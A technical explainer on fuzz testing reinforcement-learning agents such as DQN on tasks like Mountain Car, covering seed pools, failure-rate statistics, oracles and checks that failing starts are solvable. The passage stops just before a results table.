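# Fuzzing Deep Q-Network Agents to Find Initial States That Make Them Fail

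## The DQN agent, its initial states and the fuzzing loop

Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a tool repeatedly runs a program on inputs it alters at random, until some of them make the program misbehave. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used it on agents trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. One such agent is the deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each available action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. A trained DQN agent may complete its task from almost every starting position but fail from a few, and fuzzing the agent means searching for those few. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran a DQN agent on a simple driving task from 1,000 random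 starts and measured a failure rate of 1.1%.

### From a state to an action

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

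An episode is one run of the agent from an initial state, also called the start. *DreamTest* (2026) defines an episode as ending when the agent completes the task, fails, or runs out of time. The return is the total reward over the episode, and the policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions.

A DQN agent derives its policy from Q-values. The Q-value of an action a in a state s is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts greedily afterwards:

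Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ is the reward one step later, and so on, while E averages over any randomness in the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh, 2018) gives the usual rule for learning these values. After each step, the agent adds the reward r to the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state s′, then moves its old estimate slightly towards that sum, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The estimates fit in a table when there are few states, but have to be approximated when there are many. The first DQN, presented in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), did this with a neural network that read the raw screen pixels of seven Atari games.

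After training, the network's weights stay fixed. To choose an action, the agent feeds the current state into the network, which returns one Q-value for each action in a single pass. The agent then takes the action with the largest Q-value. During training, a DQN agent also takes occasional random actions to explore, but a tester switches these off.

### Mountain Car

The driving task in that experiment was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car in a valley has to reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car must rock back and forth to gather speed. The rules here are from the version in Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of reinforcement-learning environments.

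The state consists of two numbers: the car's position x, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity v, between −0.07 and 0.07. The agent has three actions, which the library numbers 0 (push left), 1 (no push) and 2 (push right). With a for the number of the action, each step updates the state as follows:

v′ = v + 0.001 (a − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3x)

x′ = x + v′

The first added term is the engine's force and the second is gravity along the slope. The environment clips position and velocity to their ranges, and a car that hits the wall at either end stops. Every step earns a reward of −1. The episode ends in success when x reaches 0.5, and otherwise ends after 200 steps. By default, the library draws the starting position uniformly from −0.6 to −0.4 and sets the starting velocity to 0.

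Suppose the car starts at rest at x = −0.5 and the agent pushes right three times.

| Step | Action | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | −0.5000 | 0.0000 |
| 1 | push right | −0.4992 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | push right | −0.4975 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | push right | −0.4951 | 0.0024 |

The car gains speed until about x = −0.39, where gravity starts to pull it back harder than the engine pushes it forward. If the agent kept pushing right, the car would stall near x = −0.27 and roll back. To reach the flag, the car has to back up the left slope first and use the speed it gains coming down.

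Because each step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, Q-values translate into numbers of steps. If the car needs n more steps to reach the flag, the discounted reward is −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). For example, with γ = 0.99, a network's estimates at the start above might correspond to 115 steps after a push left, 112 after no push and 110 after a push right. The three Q-values are then −68.5, −67.6 and −66.9, and the agent pushes right. An error of about 1% in one estimate would change the action. A single poor choice of this kind delays the car by a few steps at most, but an episode fails when these delays add up and the car doesn't reach the flag within 200 steps.

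The return, unlike the Q-value, is not discounted. An episode that reaches the flag in 120 steps has a return of −120, and one that never reaches it has a return of −200.

The update equations and the trained agent's choice of action are both deterministic, so the initial state determines the whole episode. A tester can therefore treat the agent and environment as one function that takes a position and a velocity and outputs a return and a verdict. Many other environments involve randomness. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) dealt with this in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* by running every test with the same random seed (the number that initialises a random number generator), so that the same initial state always led to the same episode.

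### Why testers change only the start

For an image classifier, the test case is the picture that goes into the network. An agent's network instead receives a series of states, up to 200 in a Mountain Car episode, and the tester supplies only the first. Lin and colleagues therefore define the test case as the initial configuration of the environment and change nothing once the agent has taken its first action.

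Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, object to altering states partway through a run because the resulting sequence may be one that could never occur, though they concede that doing so would widen the range of behaviour tested and might expose more defects. Mountain Car illustrates the problem. In one step, the engine changes the velocity by at most 0.001 and gravity changes it by at most 0.0025, so away from the walls the velocity cannot change by more than 0.0035. If a tester adds 0.03 to the velocity at step 50 and the agent then fails, it has failed in a run that is impossible under Mountain Car's equations.

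The restriction is less limiting than it seems. By the Markov property, what happens after a given state does not depend on how the car got there, so a tester can examine a mid-episode state by starting an episode in it. The run will unfold as it would have from the middle of an episode, except that the car gets a full 200 steps. The tester then has to decide whether that state is a fair place to start.

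Another way to test an agent is to override its actions instead of changing its initial states. Pang and colleagues tried this in the driving simulator CARLA, on a reinforcement-learning agent that had won the camera-only track of a CARLA competition. They ran it from 1,000 random initial states for 100 frames (ten seconds) each and turned the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. When they overrode 1% of the frames, no run ended in a collision. With 10% overridden, 2.3% of runs did, and with half overridden, 11.5% did. A competent agent recovers from isolated mistakes, so a single odd action is weak evidence of a fault, and driving with half the steering decisions overridden no longer resembles normal driving. Pang and colleagues found 164 collisions by changing only the initial states.

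Adversarial testing deliberately breaks this rule by falsifying what the agent observes during the episode. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft that receives a false altitude reading and fires its thrusters too late. Such tests measure resistance to faulty sensors or to an attacker. If the agent fails from an initial state even though every later observation is correct, the failure points to a weakness in the policy itself, provided that some sequence of actions could have completed the task from that state.

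Starting an agent in a chosen state can take some programming. According to Gross and colleagues, most environment interfaces don't let the user define the initial conditions. Mountain Car's reset function lets the user change the bounds within which it draws a random start, but a fuzzer needs more control than that. Gimitest, an open-source tool by Gross and colleagues, wraps the environment so that the tester's own code can set the state at the beginning of each run.

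### The loop

Random testing, the plainest way to look for failures, draws each start independently and learns nothing from one episode that could help to choose the next. A fuzzer keeps some of the starts it has tried and builds new ones out of them. The kept starts are called seeds, and the set of them is the seed pool. Details differ from tool to tool, but the loop runs roughly like this:

1. Fill the seed pool with initial states drawn from the allowed range, and run an episode from each to record its return.
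2. Choose a seed from the pool.
3. Mutate it, usually by adding a small random amount to one or more of its numbers, and check that the result is still an allowed start.
4. Run the agent from the mutated start until the episode ends.
5. Apply the oracle, the rule that decides whether the episode counts as a failure.
6. Store the start if the agent failed. If the agent succeeded, add the start to the pool when the episode looks promising and discard it otherwise.
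7. Go back to step 2, and stop when the budget of time or episodes has run out.

In Mountain Car, the oracle can be as simple as the rule Kang's team used, which counts a run as a failure if the car does not reach position 0.5 within 200 steps. They started each fuzzer with 10,000 seeds and let it mutate only the position, keeping the velocity fixed.

An invented example shows what step 6 contributes. Suppose the pool holds the start (−0.50, 0), from which the agent needs 112 steps. The fuzzer shifts the position by 0.03 and runs the agent from (−0.47, 0), and the car takes 161 steps. The agent has still passed, so random testing would record a success and try another start. A fuzzer guided by the return keeps this start as a seed because the return fell from −112 to −161. Some rounds later it tries (−0.46, 0), and the agent fails by running out of its 200 steps. The fuzzer found this failure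 by following falling returns, which works only where poor returns surround the failing starts.

The design comes from fuzzing ordinary software, where the inputs are files or strings and the failures are crashes and security holes. Those fuzzers usually guide their search using code coverage, a record of which parts of the program ran on a given input. Böttinger and colleagues cite AFL, a popular fuzzer that steers its search towards less-covered code. If a mutated file reaches a branch that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and mutates it further.

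A tester learns almost nothing about a DQN agent from code coverage, because the network performs the same multiplications and additions on every state, so practically any input covers all the code. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that the logic of such a program is learned rather than "coded", and it resides in the weights. Testers of image classifiers and similar networks adopted neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that a set of inputs activates. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), who built the fuzzer DLFuzz, complained that existing test methods left it low. Pang's team judged neuron coverage unsuitable for sequential tasks and replaced it with two signals that anyone watching an episode can collect, the return and the novelty of the state sequence. Novelty measures how far the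 sequence differs from those seen so far, and the team explicitly compares it to code coverage. MDPFuzz keeps a mutated start if it lowers the return or yields a novel sequence. However, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024) reports that the fuzzer did better in most cases without the novelty component.

### What the fuzzer can see, and the first tools

These two signals require no access to the network. Black-box methods work without that access, while white-box methods read the network's weights, gradients or Q-values. Among black-box methods, MDPFuzz needs the states and rewards of each episode, whereas random testing needs only the oracle's verdict.

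The distinction between white-box and black-box methods determines which tools for DQN agents also work on other agents. Lin and colleagues class two methods as white-box: DRLFuzz, which mutates seeds using the Q-network's gradient, and STARLA, which uses Q-values to summarise the states an agent passes through. Neither would work unmodified on an agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that trains the policy directly and has no Q-network. A black-box fuzzer can run on either kind of agent. However, much of the evidence on black-box fuzzers comes from agents trained with algorithms other than DQN, so they may perform differently on a DQN agent.

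The first tools appeared in 2022. In July, Pang's team presented MDPFuzz at a software-testing conference as the first black-box fuzzing framework for models that solve MDPs, and tested it on five of them, including a walking robot trained with truncated quantile critics (TQC). That autumn, *AgentFuzz*, a four-page workshop paper by Li, Wan and Özbek (2022), described a fuzzer that generates varied initial states and counts an episode as a failure when its return falls below a preset threshold. Two of its three authors later worked on DRLFuzz. Wan, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems* that DRLFuzz found 60% more failed cases than a random search. Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers in 2026 but left out AgentFuzz because they excluded methods without public code or with serious obstacles to replication.

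A DQN can also do the fuzzing instead of being the agent under test. Böttinger and colleagues trained one to fuzz a program that converts PDF files to text. Its state was a stretch of bytes from a seed file, and its actions were ways of rewriting those bytes, such as flipping random bits or inserting words from a dictionary. In one version, its reward rose with the amount of new code that the altered file caused the converter to run. It outperformed random fuzzing in early experiments. This method shares most of its vocabulary with the fuzzing of DQN agents, including seeds, mutations, states and rewards, but the faults it is meant to find are in the PDF converter rather than in the DQN.

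## Setting the range of initial states and measuring the failure rate

Before fuzzing, a tester has to set the range of allowed initial states. The agent's failure rate depends on that range, and the tester can use the rate to work out how long plain random testing would take to find a failure.

### Writing the range as a box

The usual way to write the range is to give each variable of the start its own lower and upper bound. Lin and colleagues define the allowed starts this way:

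D = { s : lowᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ highᵢ for i = 1, …, m }

Here m is the number of variables. With two variables the range is a rectangle, and with more it is a box. If the allowed initial states form a more complicated shape, Lin's team suggests enclosing it in a larger box, sampling from the box and discarding any samples outside the shape.

They set such ranges for Mountain Car and two other Gymnasium tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. In Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad.

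| Task | Variable | Default start | Lin et al.'s range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | cart position | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| | cart velocity | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| | pole angle (radians) | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.052 to 0.052 |
| | pole angular velocity | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.035 to 0.035 |
| Lunar Lander | horizontal force | −1,000 to 1,000 | −1,500 to 1,500 |
| | vertical force | −1,000 to 1,000 | −1,500 to 1,500 |
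| Mountain Car | position | −0.6 to −0.4 | −1 to 0 |
| | velocity | 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

Most of these ranges are wider than the defaults. The Cart Pole range is 18 times as wide as the default in position but narrower in angular velocity, so about 30% of the standard environment's initial states fall outside it. A tester who also wants to cover normal use should check that the new range contains the default one.

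According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, an episode ends once the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 from the centre, so the initial state has to lie within those limits. The environment doesn't limit the two velocities, so the tester has to choose their bounds. The reset function in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* example code can't set Lin's ranges because it takes a single pair of bounds for all four variables.

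A Lunar Lander state has eight numbers, but the lander always starts at the top centre of the screen, and only the initial force on it varies. The default force setting of 1,000 comes from *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of an older version, where a comment suggests 1,500 "to make game harder". The same code generates the terrain at random. Lin's team reset it with one fixed random seed, which gives every test the same terrain, so the measured failure rate applies only to that terrain. The version also matters, because version 3 fixed a fault that made the simulation non-deterministic, according to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* change log.

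### One agent, many failure rates

The failure rate p is the probability that the agent fails from an initial state drawn from a stated distribution. If the tester draws uniformly from a box, p is the fraction of the box's volume from which the agent fails. p therefore depends on the choice of box as well as on the network.

Lin's Mountain Car agent, trained with TQC, failed mostly when it started nearly at rest a little way up the right-hand slope, near position −0.3 and velocity 0. The default starting positions go no further right than −0.4, so they exclude this region. To see how this affects the failure rate, suppose an agent fails exactly when its initial position is between −0.32 and −0.28 and its initial velocity is between −0.0007 and 0.0007. These bounds are invented, but they reproduce the failure rate that Lin's team measured.

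| How the tester draws the start | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Position −0.6 to −0.4, at rest (the default) | 0% |
| Position −1 to 0, velocity −0.05 to 0.05, both uniform | 0.056% |
| The same range, but velocity from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.22% |
| Position −1 to 0, at rest | 4% |

For this reason, the failure rates of 1.1% for Kang and colleagues' DQN agent and 0.056% for Lin's TQC agent don't show that DQN is less reliable. Kang's team varied only the position, while Lin's also varied the velocity.

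The step limit also has to be the same. Lin's team says it used the continuous-action version of Mountain Car. By default, that version allows 999 steps and puts the goal at 0.45, according to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* documentation. But the team describes a limit of 200 steps and a flag at 0.5, as in the ordinary version. An agent that takes 250 steps to reach the goal would fail under the 200-step limit but pass under the 999-step limit.

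### How many random tests it takes

Suppose a tester draws n starts independently. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Let E be the expected number of tests up to and including the first failure. The tester always runs at least one test. With probability 1 − p, that test passes and the tester should expect to run another E tests. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

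If the failure rate p is small, a tester needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. The chance that n tests all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). This is about 3/p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Running only 1/p tests would find a failure about 63% of the time.

In *ProbTest*, Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025) built a similar calculation into a plug-in for Python unit tests. The tester enters a failure probability and a confidence level, and the plug-in calculates the number of runs. At 95% confidence, it requires 299 runs for a failure probability of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. They tried it on agents trained by Q-learning, which stores Q-values in a table instead of using a neural network. The randomness in these tasks came from the environment (slippery ice,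 for example) rather than from the initial state, but the arithmetic is the same. One agent needed more than 100 steps in about 0.2% of its episodes, and 2,995 runs exposed this in 99% of repeated trials, compared with the 99.8% that the formula predicts.

The weak point is that the tester has to guess the failure rate p beforehand. A tester who assumes a rate of 1% and stops after 299 tests has only a 78% chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 0.5%. Christensen's team advises testers who are unsure of p to choose the highest confidence level they can manage.

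### Checking the formula on four agents

Lin's team measured the failure rates of four agents by running 100,000 random tests on each. None was a DQN agent, but the formulas hold for any policy. The team used the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, TQC for Mountain Car, and DSAC-T for Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. Each Humanoid test starts from a standing pose, with each of 47 positions and velocities shifted by up to 0.01. Because the team retrained each agent until it failed at least once but fewer than 500 times, the rates may not be typical of these algorithms.

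The team then ran random testing until the first failure, 20 times for each agent.

| Agent | Failures in 100,000 tests | Predicted tests to first failure (1/p) | Observed average over 20 runs | Tests for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (PPO) | 226 | 442 | 491.5 | 1,325 |
| Lunar Lander (PPO) | 164 | 610 | 532.8 | 1,826 |
| Mountain Car (TQC) | 56 | 1,786 | 2,177.1 | 5,349 |
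| Humanoid (DSAC-T) | 112 | 893 | 1,261.3 | 2,674 |

The observed averages range from 13% below the predictions to 41% above them, which is about the spread that chance would produce. The number of tests to the first failure has a standard deviation of roughly 1/p, as large as its mean. Averaging 20 runs divides this by √20, which leaves a standard error of about 22% of the mean. About 95% of such averages should fall between 0.61 and 1.48 times 1/p, and all four do.

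Humanoid's average is the most extreme of the four agents'. An average at least that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is not very surprising for one agent out of four. The estimate of 112 failures also has a standard error of about 9%. The longest of the 20 Humanoid runs took 3,069 tests, close to the roughly 3,200 expected for the longest of 20.

Random testing found a failure sooner in Humanoid, with 47 variables, than in Mountain Car, with two. A grid with only two values per variable would need 2⁴⁷ tests in Humanoid, about 140 trillion, but the formula for random testing uses only the share of starts that fail, not the number of variables. This suggests that failure rates and simulation speed matter more than the number of variables, although Kang's team attributes the good results of random testing on simpler tasks to their low-dimensional state spaces.

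### When no failure turns up

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when every test passes. If p were greater than 3/n, n tests would find a failure at least 95% of the time, so after n passes the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns against treating zero observed events as proof of safety.

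After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. That many tests can still miss rare failures. Lin's Mountain Car agent fails from 0.056% of starts, and an agent with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 random tests 57% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure among n tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The bound holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, derived formulas that also account for prior assumptions about the software's reliability and allow some inputs to be more likely than others. Their approach suits an agent whose initial states in real use cluster in one part of the range. These calculations do not apply directly to a fuzzer's mutants, because the fuzzer uses earlier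 results to choose each one. Ten thousand mutants without a failure therefore do not show that the failure rate is below 0.03%.

Even when tests find failures, the measured rate is only an estimate. Kang's 1.1% comes from 11 failures in 1,000 tests, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55% to 2.0%. In the same team's much longer random runs, 0.91% of tests produced a distinct valid failure, well within that interval.

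### From tests to hours

Whether 3/p tests are affordable depends on the simulator. Kang's team averaged 626,885 random tests of Mountain Car in 12 hours, or 0.07 seconds each. In CARLA they managed only 2,377, or 18 seconds each. At those speeds, a 95% chance of at least one failure costs:

| Failure rate | Tests | Mountain Car | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 21 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3.4 minutes | 15 hours |
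| 0.01% | 29,956 | 34 minutes | 6.3 days |

These speeds are specific to one set-up. Lin's team used a newer processor and a different agent. Their Mountain Car tests took about 0.005 seconds each, and finding a failure took 10 seconds on average. Their Humanoid tests took about 0.3 seconds each, and finding the first failure took six and a half minutes. Testers can measure the speed on their own machine by timing a few hundred episodes.

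Random testing is usually enough to find a first failure in a fast simulator. It can also be enough in a slow simulator if the agent fails often. Kang's CARLA agent, trained with PPO, failed from 7.2% of starts, so random testing would find a failure after 14 tests on average, or about four minutes.

A guided fuzzer has to earn back two costs, which are the time to fill its seed pool and the extra computation on each test. Say a test takes c seconds, the fuzzer adds g seconds to each, the pool needs m seeds, and guidance makes each later test k times as likely to fail. Ignoring any failures among the seeds themselves, the fuzzer finds its first failure sooner on average if

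mc + (c + g)/(kp) < c/p

For Kang's DQN agent on Mountain Car, the right-hand side is about 6 seconds, but running the team's 10,000 seeds would take 11 minutes, which no amount of guidance could make up for. With a CARLA agent that has a failure rate of 0.1%, a pool of 100 seeds, one extra second per test and k = 3 (a guess), random testing would need about 5 hours on average and the fuzzer 2.3 hours.

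The test runs needed to build a seed pool are easy to overlook. In Lin's team's comparison, two of the fuzzers started with 2,000 randomly generated initial states from which the agent had passed. Drawing 2,000 random initial states has a 67% chance of finding at least one failure for the Mountain Car agent and a 99% chance for the Cart Pole agent, before the fuzzer mutates any of them.

Guidance helps more when the tester wants to find more than a first failure. For example, an agent with a failure rate of 1.1% might fail from two clusters of initial states, a large one covering 1.09% of the range and a small one covering 0.01%. Random testing would find the large cluster after about 92 tests and the small one after about 10,000.

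The statistical remedy for rare events is to sample more heavily where they are likely. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) recommends this for checking game simulators that language models have written as code, because random play seldom triggers a rare rule. In the invented Mountain Car example, a tester who suspects that slow starts cause failures could draw velocities from −0.005 to 0.005 instead of −0.05 to 0.05. The expected number of tests needed to find a failure would drop from 1,786 to 179. By counting each failure as a tenth, the tester could still estimate how often tests over the original range would fail from a slow start, but would learn nothing about faster starts.

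## Judging whether a failed episode is the agent's error

A tester has to judge both whether an episode failed and whether a better agent could have succeeded from the same start. If a simulated car starts at full speed one metre from a wall, it will crash whatever the agent does, so the crash is not evidence of a fault in the agent.

Pang and colleagues' formal definition of what MDPFuzz looks for covers both whether an episode failed and whether the failure is the agent's error. Running a policy π for M steps from a valid, solvable initial state s₀ produces the states s₀, s₁, …, s_M₋₁. The start s₀ is "crash-triggering" if some state sₜ with t > 0 is a crash state. The condition t > 0 excludes starts in which the crash has already happened. "Valid" means that the start is realistic in that environment, and "solvable" means that an optimal policy could run from s₀ without ever entering a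 crash state. A crash counts as a failure, and it is also the agent's error because the start was solvable.

### Deciding that an episode failed

The simplest oracle is a list of forbidden states. Pang's team counted collisions in CARLA, in an aircraft collision-avoidance system and in a game where several agents must share a space. For BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot in Gymnasium, they counted falls. Few people would dispute that these are failures, but the rule misses any failure that isn't on the list. A CARLA agent that never moves will pass because it hits nothing. The rule also misses failures that happen after the tester stops watching, which was after 100 frames for the CARLA agent trained by reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues addressed the problem of the motionless agent by also counting a CARLA run as a failure if the car doesn't reach its destination within 200 steps.

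*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) used a much shorter window, counting a failure only if the game ended within ten steps of the start. A short window ties the failure closely to the start, but it misses a mistake that takes 30 steps to end the game.

Mountain Car has no forbidden state, so the oracle counts an episode as a failure if the car hasn't reached the goal within 200 steps. This rule treats a car that needs 201 steps the same as one that would rock in the valley forever. To distinguish them, the tester can rerun each failed start with a higher limit, such as 1,000 steps. In Cart Pole, by contrast, an agent passes if it keeps the pole up until the limit of 500 steps.

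AgentFuzz judges failure by a threshold on the return, so the number of failures depends on where the tester sets that threshold. In an invented example, a Mountain Car agent runs from 1,000 initial states. It reaches the flag within 120 steps in 700 episodes, in 121 to 150 steps in 220, in 151 to 180 steps in 60, and in 181 to 199 steps in 9. It never reaches the flag in the other 11.

| Count as a failure if the return is | Failures |
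|---|---|
| below −120 | 300 |
| below −150 | 80 |
| below −180 | 20 |
| below −199 | 11 |

The agent is the same in every row. Only the last threshold closely matches the step-limit rule, but not exactly, because a car that reaches the flag on step 200 has the same return as one that never reaches it.

In other tasks, every threshold on the return may misclassify some episodes. Lin and colleagues found that their Lunar Lander agent, trained with PPO, landed safely but earned low returns from some starts in the middle of the range. A threshold high enough to catch every crash could also count some of these safe landings as failures. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the paper on STARLA, separates functional faults, such as unsafe actions, from reward faults, in which the agent earns less than it should. A driverless car that ignores stop signs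 has a functional fault but may arrive sooner and earn a high return, so a threshold on the return would miss the fault.

The strictest oracle counts any performance below the optimum as a failure, so a car that takes 161 steps to reach the flag when 90 would do has failed. But the tester seldom knows the optimum. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead compare the agent's returns from pairs of starts, one easier than the other. A good agent should earn at least as much on average from the easier start. They run the agent N times from each start and report the easier one if its return was lower in all N comparisons. They used this oracle while training agents, with DQN on one task and PPO on five, to find starts worth retraining on.

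If the returns from the two starts follow the same distribution, the easier start has at most a 50% chance of doing worse in each comparison, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 2ᴺ, or about 0.1% for N = 10. However, the rule misses many real cases. If the easier start does worse in 90% of comparisons, it will do worse in all ten only 35% of the time. The rule is also unlikely to flag an agent that is equally slow from both starts.

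### An odd action is not yet an error

Judging single actions would be quicker but too strict, because an agent can correct itself in later steps. Many tests of image classifiers do judge single outputs, reporting a fault if a slight change to the picture changes the network's answer. But when Pang's team forced the steering from almost straight (0.02) to a clear right turn (0.5) two seconds into one CARLA run, the car was driving normally again within a few frames.

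The full results of the experiment in which they overrode the steering in 1,000 runs show how rarely such commands lead to a collision.

| Frames with forced steering | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 11.5% |

At 1%, the change affects a single frame of each run. There were no collisions in 1,000 runs, so by the rule of three, a single wrong steering command causes a collision less than about 0.3% of the time. An oracle that counted every such command as an error would therefore almost always be wrong. But the experiment used random frames, so one wrong command at the worst moment might still cause a collision.

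### Establishing that a start is solvable

The easiest method is to limit the initial states to ones that should all be solvable. In CARLA, Pang's team started the tested car at rest and relied on the simulator to keep other vehicles from causing a crash, so the agent could always avoid a collision by staying put. All of their mutated starts also passed CARLA's own check for abnormal starts. They capped aircraft speeds at 1,100 feet per second. In BipedalWalker, they kept the first 20 frames of ground flat and put a flat stretch between any two hurdles.

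This adds no work to each test, but it relies on a general argument about the task instead of showing that each initial state is solvable. The argument also depends on the oracle. A car that stays put avoids every collision, but it fails under Kang's rule because it never reaches its destination. Switching to that rule therefore requires establishing solvability again.

Betten's team measured how many failures found without task-specific precautions of this kind are the agent's error. They ran MDPFuzz on four small versions of Atari games, with agents trained by PPO, and collected at least 20,000 failures. They then ran other strong PPO agents from the same starts and called a start solvable if at least one of them passed.

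| Game | Failures from starts confirmed as solvable |
|---|---|
| Seaquest | 89% |
| Asterix | 74% |
| Breakout | 63% |
| Space Invaders | 38% |

The remaining starts aren't proven unsolvable, since a better agent might have passed. But the checking agents were strong, and Betten and colleagues suspect that many of those starts were impossible. In Space Invaders, a tester who counted every failure as the agent's error might be wrong more than half the time.

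Kang's team checked failures with a second, independently trained agent for each task. They accepted a failure only if this agent succeeded from the same start, so that no fuzzer in their comparison would get credit for finding impossible starts. For the DQN agent on Mountain Car, the checker was a PPO agent with a failure rate of 0% in random testing. For BipedalWalker, it was a soft actor-critic (SAC) agent, also with a failure rate of 0%, and for CARLA, it was a policy called CaRL, with a failure rate of 2.5%. The method works on any policy because it needs only the outcomes of the two runs.

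In a deterministic environment, if the second policy succeeds, the actions it took prove that the initial state is solvable. If both agents fail, the tester discards the case as invalid, even though the state may still be solvable. The method therefore misses errors that the two agents share, perhaps because both saw few states of that kind in training, and keeps only those specific to the tested agent.

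The loss depends on how often both agents fail from the same start. In CARLA, the tested agent failed from 7.2% of random starts and the checker from 2.5%. If the failures were independent, the check would discard 2.5% of the tested agent's errors. If the tested agent also failed from every start where the checker failed, the check would discard 35% of them (2.5/7.2). A fuzzer could increase the loss because it concentrates on difficult starts, where the checker is also more likely to fail.

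More checkers reduce the loss. They add relatively few episodes, since only failed starts need checking. With a failure rate of 1.1%, one checker adds about 1.1% to the number of episodes and 15 checkers add at most 16.5%. For driving software, a tester can also modify the tested planner and see whether the failure goes away. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) describes doing this and then applying a second method that doesn't depend on the planner. In simulations with a diverse set of driving policies, 15 of 153 failures in a right-turn scene and 80 of 235 in a crossing remained unavoidable.

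Lin's team identified the most difficult starting states in each range and verified that these were solvable, instead of checking each failure individually. They concluded that every failure in the range was the agent's fault. Because they had changed the default ranges for Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, they published an "oracle agent" for each so that others could check that the failures were solvable.

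This needs no second run during fuzzing, but the conclusion holds only if the tester has correctly identified the hardest starts. In Lunar Lander, Lin's team took these to be the four corners of the range. Cart Pole has 16 corners, but Humanoid has 47 variables, which give it far too many corners to test.

**Planning.** If the set of states is small enough, a program can search directly for a solution. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* describes a search for a "reference trace", a sequence of steps that completes the task. Finding one from a given start shows that the start is solvable. An exhaustive search can also show that a start is unsolvable, which can't be established by checkers failing to solve it, however many are tried.

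Mountain Car is small enough for a tester to calculate whether the car can reach the flag in time from a given initial state. The tester could divide position and velocity into a 1,000 by 1,000 grid and work backwards from the flag, recording the fewest steps needed from each cell. With three actions and up to 200 steps, this takes about 600 million simple calculations, which a desktop computer can do in minutes at most. The grid rounds off positions and velocities, so the tester should replay each solution in the real environment before relying on it.

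### Comparing a start with an easier version of itself

The methods described so far need a second agent, a planner or a sound argument about the range. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses only the agent under test. If the agent succeeds from one initial state but fails from an easier version of it, the easier state must have been solvable, so the failure is the agent's error.

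For environments with randomness, they state this in terms of probabilities. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from start s, and P*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. Start t is a relaxation of s, meaning an easier version, if for every policy that handles s there is one that does at least as well from t under the same random events. It follows that P*(s) ≥ P*(t). Now suppose the agent fails more often from the easier start. Then

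P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

so the agent fails from t more often than it has to.

The tester supplies the rule for making a start easier or harder. In Highway, a driving game that the team wrote, removing a car ahead of the agent makes the start easier and adding one at a safe distance makes it harder. To make starts easier, the team lowered the ground in Lunar Lander and smoothed it in BipedalWalker. To make them harder, they raised it in Lunar Lander and roughened it in BipedalWalker. For each failed start, the program tries up to 500 harder versions and reports an error if the agent succeeds from any of them. The changes have to be small because an agent that fails from one start will rarely succeed from a much harder one.

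Highway used a DQN agent and was simple enough for the team to calculate exactly which starts were errors. The table gives the average number of errors each method found among about 1,000 starts.

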